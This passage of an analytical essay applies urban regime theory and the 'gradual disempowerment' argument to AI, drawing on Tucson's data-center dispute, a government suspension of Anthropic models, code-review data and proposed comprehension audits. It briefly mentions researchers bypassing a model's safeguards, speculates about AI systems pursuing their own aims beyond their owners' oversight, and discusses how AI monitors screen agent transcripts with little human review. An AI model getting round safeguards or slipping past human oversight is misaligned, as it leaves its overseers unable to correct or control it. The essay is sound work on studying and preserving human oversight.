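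Marana is weak evidence for this. Beale's representatives had already talked to officials there before Tucson's vote, and in July 2025 Tucson's web page mentioned studies for a third site outside city limits. The company probably wanted several sites from the beginning. Marana's mayor, Jon Post, was open to a company buying farmland and using the farms' water rights for a data center, because he thought it would use much less water than crops. He didn't want the town to become known for data centers, however. The town's planning commission later recommended rezoning about 600 acres for a data center.

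The plans for other sites came from different organizations. SpaceX proposed a $50 billion AI campus in Cochise County, with a hearing due on December 9, 2026 (Migoya, 2026, *Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center*). The Arizona Daily Star reported that the Air Force invited companies to build AI data centers on 300 acres of Davis-Monthan, its base in Tucson. The federal government owns that land, so the city's new rules may have little effect there. Demand for sites was high enough that these proposals might well have been made even if the council had welcomed Project Blue. To find out how often refusal displaces a project, researchers would have to track the same developers after both approvals and refusals.

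A statewide moratorium, unlike a city's, can stop a developer from turning to the next county. One speaker at Tucson's hearing in August 2026 pointed to New York, which had passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centers, and said that 15 other states were considering similar measures. But a statewide moratorium requires more people to agree, and in Maine a veto defeated one. A company can also go to another state or wait a year. Supporters of New York's moratorium meant to use the time to write stronger regulations, so it would do more than delay projects if they succeeded.

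### A growth machine without many newcomers

Much of the support for Project Blue came from the interests Molotch would have expected. KGUN 9's *The Chamber of Southern Arizona backs $3.6 billion Project Blue data center* reports that the regional chamber called it the largest economic project in the area's history. TEP would have gained its biggest customer. After the council's vote, the chamber's treasurer declined to comment because of a nondisclosure agreement, so a local business leader knew things about the project that he could not discuss publicly.

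In Marana, the landowners who stand to gain from a rezoning fit the thesis even better. The Kai Family Trust owns about half of the land that Beale wanted to rezone, and the mayor named Kai Farms and other farms as possible sources of water. The other half belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which is based in Utah.

Other facts fit Molotch's theory less well. The county owned Project Blue's land and wanted tax revenue, and it had no private fortune to make from the sale. More important, a data center hardly starts the chain of events that Molotch meant by growth. With 180 employees, it does little for a landlord across town, so most property owners have no strong reason to fight for it. This may be one reason opponents won over the entire council fairly easily, though the secrecy and the drought probably mattered more.

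The companies with the most money also had no particular attachment to Tucson. Amazon said after the vote that it had no commitment to Project Blue and was considering many regions, and it later dropped out. Beale was looking for sites nationwide. Molotch's thesis allows for this, since he ranked investment by national and international firms as the main constraint on local growth elites. On that reading, the chamber and the supervisors were competing for an investment they could attract but not control. The thesis explains who in Tucson wanted the data center, but the project survived mostly because of a land contract, a utility agreement and a change of cooling system.

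Regime theory better explains the project's survival, because it directs attention to who controlled each resource. But the partners in Project Blue don't look much like a regime either. Atlanta's bankers needed the mayor's help repeatedly and lived with the results of their bargains. Once a data center has its land, permits and power contract, its owner needs little from local government, and the city's web page listed this as an advantage. A company in that position has less reason than a downtown bank to care about the schools or the next mayor. It may pay taxes and give to scholarships, as Beale promised to, without becoming the lasting partner that residents would need for a program of their own.

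## Gradual disempowerment: the argument that people could keep authority and lose capacity

Tucson's dispute was about who would supply a data center with land, water and electricity. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines what could happen if the AI running in such buildings replaced the human participation on which institutions depend. It argues that people could gradually lose influence over governments, economies and cultures without anyone seizing power. This could happen even if people kept the right to vote and every AI system followed its instructions.

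### Why institutions serve people, and why they might stop

Governments and markets produce much but far from all of what people want. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this to two kinds of human influence over these institutions. People exert one deliberately, for example when they vote, strike or boycott a company. People also influence institutions without intending to, because institutions cannot run without human labor and thought. Payments for labor have made up about 60 percent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Most firms that want to grow must therefore hire people and sell things to them, whether or not the owners care about anyone's welfare.

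States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they rely on most citizens to obey the law without being forced. Officials and police officers can refuse orders, which limits even dictators. Rentier states, which are funded by oil revenue or similar income, depend less on their people. They can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so they have less reason to respond to everyone else.

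The next step in the argument is that AI could replace people in most of these roles. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and workers could move to others, but AI may eventually do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply. Firms that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to firms that didn't, and governments would fear falling behind their rivals. The expectation of replacement could be enough to start the process, since a student who thinks AI will soon do all the accounting has less reason to study accounting, and employers have less reason to train her.

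Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $70 billion of it from taxes on wages. A strike that stops a tenth of all work for a year would cost the government $7 billion in wage taxes. Twenty years later, the government still raises $100 billion, but $90 billion comes from taxes on the profits of highly automated companies and only $10 billion from taxes on wages. The same strike would now cost it $1 billion in wage taxes. Every citizen still has one vote, but between elections the government has much less reason to worry about what workers think.

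This could happen even if every AI system did exactly as its operator asked. One system might collect taxes, another raise a company's profits, and a third draft the regulations a minister wanted. Nobody would have told them to make sure citizens could still understand the regulations or bargain with the minister. Fixing one problem could also make another worse. If the government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would have money to live on, but they would rely for it on a government that no longer needed them.

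Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment if people stay comfortable but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs, which could plausibly end in human extinction.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Oil money has made some governments less responsive, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them generously, partly because they vote. This suggests votes can protect people whose labor the state doesn't need. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state does need. No state has yet stopped needing workers, so the claim about a whole population remains a prediction.

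Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that worsens the problem but none that would slow it. They describe a society heading for catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although new technologies have often provoked organized resistance. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't stop the process, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. But wealthy companies sometimes lose, as Beale did before Tucson's council. Jedlička is right that resistance could change the course of events, but it is less clear that it would preserve people's capacity, because much of it consists of refusing things.

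### Partners who want something

In both regime theory and the gradual disempowerment argument, influence depends on what people contribute, and formal authority alone is not enough, as Stone argued about American cities. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear, most citizens would be in the position of Atlanta's poor residents, who had votes but little else that the governing coalition needed.

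Atlanta is also a problem for the argument, because the city cleared the homes of poor residents even though it needed their work. An institution's need for labor protects workers mainly when they can withhold it together or exchange it for something. Baltimore's church members had small deposits, but they won mortgages from the banks because they had organized. The influence people got just from being needed was therefore probably weaker and more unequal than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, and some people have much less of it to lose than others.

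The two theories differ most over who the partners are. Atlanta's bankers wanted expressways and a stadium, so a mayor could bargain with them. An AI system that evaluates loans may not want anything. If it doesn't, the mayor's real partner is the bank that uses the system or the company that owns it. Kulveit and colleagues allow for this possibility, in which a few people gain power at everyone else's expense. But they also think power could pass to the AI systems, some of which might effectively own themselves.

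In the near term, owners and users seem the more likely partners. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. Regime theory would apply to this period with few changes, since a researcher could ask who can withhold the AI and what they want in return. The theory would be harder to apply if AI systems pursued their own aims, or if even their owners could no longer follow what they were doing.

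Atlanta's regime also governed only one city for a few decades, and people it excluded could move away or wait for it to weaken. The loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be worldwide and permanent, so evidence that some people have lost influence in some places would not be enough to establish it.

### An illustration with ten wins a year

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A town uses AI to plan the maintenance of its water system. Each year residents and council members object to ten of the AI's proposals, and they win all ten disputes. In the first year, the town's engineers could do 60 percent of the planning without AI. By the end of the second year, they can do only 20 percent, because the most experienced engineers have retired and the town has not replaced them. The system will keep working safely only if the town completes at least 50 percent of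 the planning.

| | First year | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disputes that people won | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Share of the task they can complete without AI | 60% | 20% |
| Share they need to complete | 50% | 50% |
| Result if the AI became unavailable | Success, by 10 points | Failure, by 30 points |

Someone who followed the town's decisions, as Dahl did in New Haven, would find a perfect record in both years. If the engineers' share fell steadily during the second year, it dropped below 50 percent after three months, probably on a day with no vote.

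The example shows that we cannot judge people's capacity from their record of victories, but not that using AI reduces that capacity. If the engineers had learned from the AI, their share might have risen to 80 percent, with the same ten wins. The fall to 20 percent matters only if the town may someday have to manage without the AI, or needs a credible alternative when it negotiates with the supplier.

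### Nineteen days without two AI models

People can still win real disputes about AI. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners working on cybersecurity. On June 12, the US government ordered the company under export controls to keep foreign nationals from using either one. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it turned both off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order but said it was complying.

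According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Officials lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos returned only for American organizations the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). OpenAI had also limited the release of a new model at the administration's request. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) mentions the continuing risk that the government could turn Anthropic's models off again.

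This is strong evidence that a government can stop a leading AI company's newest product within hours. But the company had to obey the law and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so the episode is weak evidence about whether people could prevail over AI systems that tried to resist them.

The case also leaves open how much the government could do without Anthropic's help. Amazon's researchers found the problem, and Anthropic fixed it by training a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, tested the safeguards before and after the change, so officials had some expertise of their own. Anthropic then promised staff, computing power and safety expertise for further government testing. As in Stone's cities, officials had the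 authority and a private partner had many of the resources. This help may make the government better at judging AI models, but it could also make it dependent on a company it is supposed to check.

The withdrawal also did not test how much the public depends on AI, because the two models had been available for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. It would be much harder to turn off a system that hospitals and tax offices had used for three years. Even if that happened, measuring their dependence would require finding out whether people did the work themselves or switched to another company's AI.

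### When AI adds to what people can do

The town's engineers might reasonably object to a test that takes their tools away. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that losing a skill can be harmless if people gain others and end up able to do more. Its example is that hardly anyone can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but people with matches are better at lighting fires than their ancestors were. On this view, AI could greatly increase a small town's governing capacity by giving it the planning ability of a large city.

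How people use AI seems to affect which skills they learn. Chin and colleagues describe a study of management consultants in which those who worked closely with AI throughout a project learned new AI skills. Those who delegated only selected tasks improved in their own field, while those who handed over most of their thinking gained neither kind of skill. In another set of experiments, people practiced with an AI assistant that the researchers then withdrew without warning. They solved 57 percent of a set of fraction problems, compared with 73 percent for people who had never had the assistant, and they gave up more often. The difference is substantial, but it doesn't show that the effect lasts or that people would do worse in jobs where they could keep the assistant.

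Chin and colleagues offer a better test than asking what people can do alone. They define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway. People must also be able to change their goals when their circumstances or wishes change. To achieve a goal, they need some way to observe what is happening, decide what to do and do it, and enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The people or systems helping them must also not work at cross-purposes.

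By this definition, the town with the 20 percent score might still be in control. Suppose its residents decide they want a cleaner river more than cheap water. If the AI reliably helps them get a cleaner river, and they can choose something else next year, they are still in control even though they have lost a skill. But if they can reject every plan that would pollute the river and can't get anyone to produce a plan for cleaning it, they have a veto but aren't in control. Winning disputes is therefore a poor measure of this kind of control too.

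Chin and colleagues' definition, however, makes what counts as plausible and reliable depend on the context and on the people who set the goals. People who had come to want only what an AI company was offering could therefore appear to be fully in control. Stone raised a similar difficulty when he suggested that New Haven's officials wanted the projects they could find partners for. The requirement that people be able to reset their goals helps only if someone checks whether they could achieve a goal that the company disliked.

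### Dependence on electricity

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation alone does not disempower people. They may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing whoever does the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. For example, almost nobody in a rich country could produce enough electricity for a household alone, and a long blackout would be a disaster, but we don't normally think that the electric company rules us. Regulators limit what it can charge, other engineers could run the grid, and a government could replace its owners.

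This is a good answer to anyone who treats all dependence as a loss of power. But the comparison also shows how much depends on the safeguards, because a right to replace a supplier is of little use without the capacity to do so. Tucson's voters, for example, rejected an agreement with their electric company but remained its customers.

Unlike electricity, AI may also help regulate the companies that supply it, by drafting their rules and evaluating whether they follow them. If officials can't judge that advice without using more AI, they have lost part of what makes dependence on electricity safe. Competition would help, since officials could compare advice from different companies. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88 percent of the market for businesses' access to language models by late 2025. Three suppliers are much better than one, but their models may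 have similar training data and make the same mistakes.

### What a veto is worth

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that protection against some kinds of disempowerment will be political, because people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. One could go further and argue that people don't need to run anything as long as they can reliably refuse what they dislike. A family that can't design a house can still reject an architect's drawings until it gets a house it wants. An AI company that needed public approval would likewise have to keep improving its offer.

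A reliable veto is enough to keep people from using a dangerous model, just as it was enough for San Francisco's antiregime to keep a street unchanged. But when people need something done, the value of a veto depends on what happens after they use it.

Suppose the town rates water plans from 0 to 100, and its own engineers can produce one worth 40. It will reject anything worse, so a supplier has to offer at least 40. Once the engineers can produce only a plan worth 10, the town may have to accept one worth 15. The town keeps its full legal right to refuse, and it may still win ten disputes a year over details, but the supplier can now offer much less. Competing suppliers could push the offers back up, but without competition, the town's veto protects it less as its engineers lose capacity.

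To use a veto well, people must also be able to recognize a bad offer. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that each time an institution bypasses human judgment, it becomes less able to exercise that judgment later. People could eventually keep their votes and formal authority but lack the expertise and standing to contest an AI's decisions. This is a prediction about mid-century, and institutions could prevent it by making officials practice their judgment. Still, it shows a limit to the veto argument, because a family can usually tell whether it likes a house, but a council may not notice that its water plan is poor until the pipes fail.

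### Getting skills back

People can also reverse a bad decision to rely on AI. The payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and did the work of 700 agents. It resolved routine requests in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff. But service in unusual cases got much worse, and the chief executive admitted the company had cut costs too far and promised to rehire people. Klarna had a commercial reason to change course, which is the sort of corrective feedback that Jedlička finds missing from the gradual scenarios.

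Chin and colleagues recommend giving AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps and keeping a plan for doing the work without it. Klarna could reverse course fairly easily because plenty of people still knew how to talk to unhappy customers. Rebuilding is harder if a whole profession has shrunk, because new people need teachers and several years of training before an organization can hire them. At five percentage points a year, the town in the example would need six years to restore its capacity from 20 percent to 50. It could manage that with six years' warning, but Anthropic's customers had no warning in June.

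Competition could also discourage towns from paying engineers to practice without AI. A town that did so would spend more than its neighbors and, in most years, have no better water. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of pressure to wear down those who resist. But fire departments and armies also pay people to practice for emergencies that may never come, so competition need not always prevent such practice. Governments could require it and share its cost, provided they acted while there were still enough engineers to train new ones.

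## AI in software and research work: who approves and who produces

Some software companies already work much like the imaginary town with the water system. AI writes most of the code, and people keep the right to reject it. Developers usually submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. A colleague reads each change, may ask for corrections, and approves it before it becomes part of the product. Each pull request is a small decision with a recorded result, so software is unusually easy to study by Dahl's method.

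AI writes an especially large share of the code at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), the company gave that figure in a securities filing. The figure doesn't show who decided what the code should do, or whether anyone at Anthropic could have repaired it without Claude.

### How Anthropic arrived at 26 percent

Anthropic has also estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of all the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy whose lowest level had 378 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out each kind of task, and a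 separate Claude model rated the degree of automation from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy), using a scale from the research group Epoch AI.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the definition of level 4, "Leads", as "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask". At this level, a person still supervises, corrects and approves the work, but doesn't have to understand it. None of the work Anthropic measured reached level 5.

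A jump from under 1 to 26 percent of tasks in six months may exaggerate the change, because a task counts only once AI does most of the work. Suppose AI's share of the work in 26 of 100 equally large tasks grows from 45 to 55 percent. The number of tasks that count rises from 0 to 26, but AI's share of all the work grows by only 2.6 percentage points. Claude also rated its own share of the work, so having the people who did the tasks independently rate a sample of them would be a useful check.

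People cannot watch all the work that AI agents do. IT之家 reports that one of Anthropic's automated monitors flags about 100,000 transcripts each week, and that about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. These monitors look for dangerous behavior and don't replace ordinary code review, but they show how much people already rely on AI to decide what they should review.

### A company that doubled its output

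The best evidence on review comes from a mid-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for as much AI as they wanted. By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labeled about 90 percent of them as AI-authored.

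AI may not explain the whole increase. He and colleagues compared output before and after developers adopted AI, allowed for changes that affected everyone, and found a gain of about 1.5 times. The developers don't seem to have met the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The share of changes that later had to be undone did not rise.

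Review changed much more. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the company's pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that AI reviewed rose from 19 to 84 percent. For every 100 pull requests at the start of this period, there were about 310 at the end, so these shares imply that the number no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

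Reviewers were working harder than before. The number of pull requests on which a person wrote a comment rose by about two-thirds, to 65 of 310, even though the share fell from 39 to 21 percent. Most of the additional pull requests were approved without comment.

The steady revert rate is good news, but people can undo a mistake only after somebody notices it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain, and that their checks "do not show the value of the added code". They also studied only one company, which was keen on AI, and the gains were small and uncertain in its older programs.

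The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, while the share that people read also fell. Someone counting only decisions might have concluded that people were becoming stricter. People may have rejected a larger share than before, but they were reading a smaller one, and authors probably abandoned some of the unmerged pull requests.

Bodkin and colleagues found that people working on open-source AI projects still reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, as they had in early 2024. But by June 2026 their comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46 percent of the earlier rate, and to 36 percent for pull requests with signs of AI use. Fewer comments could mean that the code had improved, that automated checks had already caught the small errors, or that reviewers were approving code they had barely read. Daniel Selsam, a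 researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

AI reviewers may well catch more bugs than tired colleagues. But developers have also learned about each other's code through review. A company that hands review to AI could end up with better code that fewer people understand.

### More code, but how many more products?

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

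This is roughly what one would expect if coding is only part of the job. Suppose a release takes 100 days, with 36 spent coding and 64 spent on other work, such as deciding what to build, testing it and reviewing it. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and the other work does not speed up, the 36 days shrink to 13 and the release takes 77 days. The team can then make about 30 percent more releases a year.

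Releases are an imperfect measure too, since a team may put more into each one. Downloads partly reflect whether people want the software, though new software may take time to find users. Still, the results suggest that the doubling of pull requests that He and colleagues found does not mean the company accomplished twice as much for its customers.

AI research shows a similar gap, here between the growth in code and the pace of progress. Anthropic's filing put daily code per engineer at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Globaia reports that METR, an independent evaluator, examined the company from August to October 2026 and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speedup, mainly because it helped researchers. Doubling the pace of progress is a very large effect, though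 much smaller than the increase in code.

### What conversations can and cannot show

*Who's in Charge?* instead examines how AI affects the people who consult it. Two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two worked at Anthropic, whose product they studied. To avoid reading private messages, the researchers used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for whether they might give users false beliefs, replace users' moral judgments with Claude's, or lead users to act against their own values.

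Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Risks were more common when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. Some users repeatedly asked Claude for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, and a few later regretted sending them because the messages did not sound like them.

Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of favorable ratings than average. Among conversations with user feedback, the risks also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may be because the people sending feedback changed.

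The study mostly measured the potential for harm, since a single conversation rarely shows what someone did afterward. It shows even less about collective influence. One of the study's examples is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. AI might mislead her about the forest, push her toward a judgment she doesn't share, or write a public comment that misstates her view. But even if she avoided all of these problems and submitted an accurate comment, she could still have no effect on what gets built, and the study would not count her as disempowered.

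The definition also leaves out most losses of skill. A developer who can no longer repair a program without AI counts as disempowered only if the loss distorts her understanding or stops her from acting on her values. This is reasonable for studying individuals, but governing capacity could fall a lot even if the rate of disempowerment in conversations is low.

### Measuring dependence by what it costs

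Kulveit and colleagues call for research to estimate how disempowered people have become, protect the influence they still have, and explain how large systems of people and AI behave. They offer some proposals but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the disempowerment. Labor's share of national output and the share that consumers buy, both of which governments already measure, are relevant to their economic argument. A steady fall in both would be a warning that the economy needed people less.

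A company could similarly compare its AI bill with its payroll. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on the coding tool Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If a developer costs $12,000 a month, the later figure is about 7 percent of that. By this measure, people were still doing nearly all the work, although AI was writing most of the code. A company can depend heavily on a cheap supplier, so a measure based on spending may show that dependence too late.

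OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures AI work by time instead of spending. By mid-August, AI agents in its research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Time tracks the growth of AI work better than spending does, but an agent may run for many hours and accomplish little.

### Four indicators from the study of cities

A more direct question, drawn from regime studies, is what each party could do without the others. No published work seems to apply regime theory to software teams, so the indicators in the table are extrapolated from research on cities, and nobody has tested them. They also don't make a software team a regime, because an employer can give its developers orders, while no mayor of Atlanta could give orders to a banker. But the employer cannot order an AI supplier to keep serving it, or make a developer understand code she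 has never read.

The table applies the indicators to the engineering staff He and colleagues studied, because few teams have such detailed records.

| Indicator | What the records show | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who contributes which resource | AI wrote most changes; people started the work and reviewed 68 percent of it | Who supplied the ideas, and who understood the result |
| What the team can complete if one party withdraws | Output before and after developers adopted AI | Output if they lost AI now |
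| How long replacement takes | The company moved from one AI tool to another | Time for people to take over work from AI |
| Who chooses the agenda | An executive set the target for output | Who proposed each project, and which ones the team dropped |

On the first indicator, people may contribute more than counting code would show. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people usually made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well. AI therefore still depends on its partners for expertise as a resource, at least for now.

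Without AI, the company's developers might now be slower than they were in 2025. Before the push for AI, they managed 21 pull requests a month, a little under half their current output. But the company's code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines between 2024 and 2026, and people had not reviewed a good part of the additions. To find out how much developers can do without AI, the company could take it away from randomly chosen teams for two weeks and see which ordinary tasks they finished, including urgent repairs.

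We can also ask how many changes would still go out if the human reviewers stopped work. Late in the study, the company began letting AI approve some changes. Each change that can go out without a person's approval reduces the reviewers' bargaining power, even if they keep the formal right to refuse.

OpenAI has reported a partial test of withdrawal. In August 2026 it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems because the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power assigned to training and experiments on Astra models fell by 59 percent, but growth in work on other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. The company could enforce a limit on its own researchers, but they put most of the blocked resources to other uses, much as Project Blue found another way to cool its servers. The figures measure computing power, not completed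 research, and the researchers still had AI to help them.

Replacement time is the hardest of the four to estimate from existing records. The company studied by He and colleagues phased out the coding tool Cursor in February 2026, about seven months after its records of Claude Code began. This shows that the company could replace one AI tool with another, but not that people could replace either tool. At OpenAI, attendance fell at sessions where staff helped researchers fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them so that it could work on other improvements. OpenAI links the decline to AI agents that are good at troubleshooting. Asking an agent may save everyone time, but the sessions also gave people a chance to learn to solve such problems.

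Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to check what people still understand. Independent experts would choose a piece of work at short notice and spend up to about 90 minutes questioning the people responsible for it, who could not let AI answer for them. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause releases that depended on it. When an expert on an important system left, the remaining staff would have about two months to learn it before they had to stop changing it. Nobody has measured how long such learning takes. The audits are untested, and no leading AI company has published measures of how well its staff understand AI's work.

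Audits would take fairly little work if the company sampled its projects. If a quarter of the projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random would give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 percent would fail, the company would need to audit 90. People also only have to explain a system in an audit, which is easier than rebuilding it.

People still seem to choose the agenda at the leading companies. OpenAI says its staff set research priorities and decide whether to release a model, and that high-level planning accounts for a tiny part of what its agents write. But the amount of text is a poor measure of influence over an agenda. An agent can recommend dropping a project in one sentence, and a researcher with many results to read may accept the recommendation.

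Stone's argument that preferences depend partly on what looks feasible suggests a less obvious risk. People may keep making the choices but choose what their partners make easy. In the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in newer programs and by an uncertain 12 percent in older ones. A manager might sensibly respond by starting another new product and putting off repairs to the old billing system, even if AI never recommended it. The study does not show whether this happened. To check, a company could ask its developers and customers each January which problems they most want solved, before anyone estimates how much AI could help. In December, it could review which of those problems it had solved.
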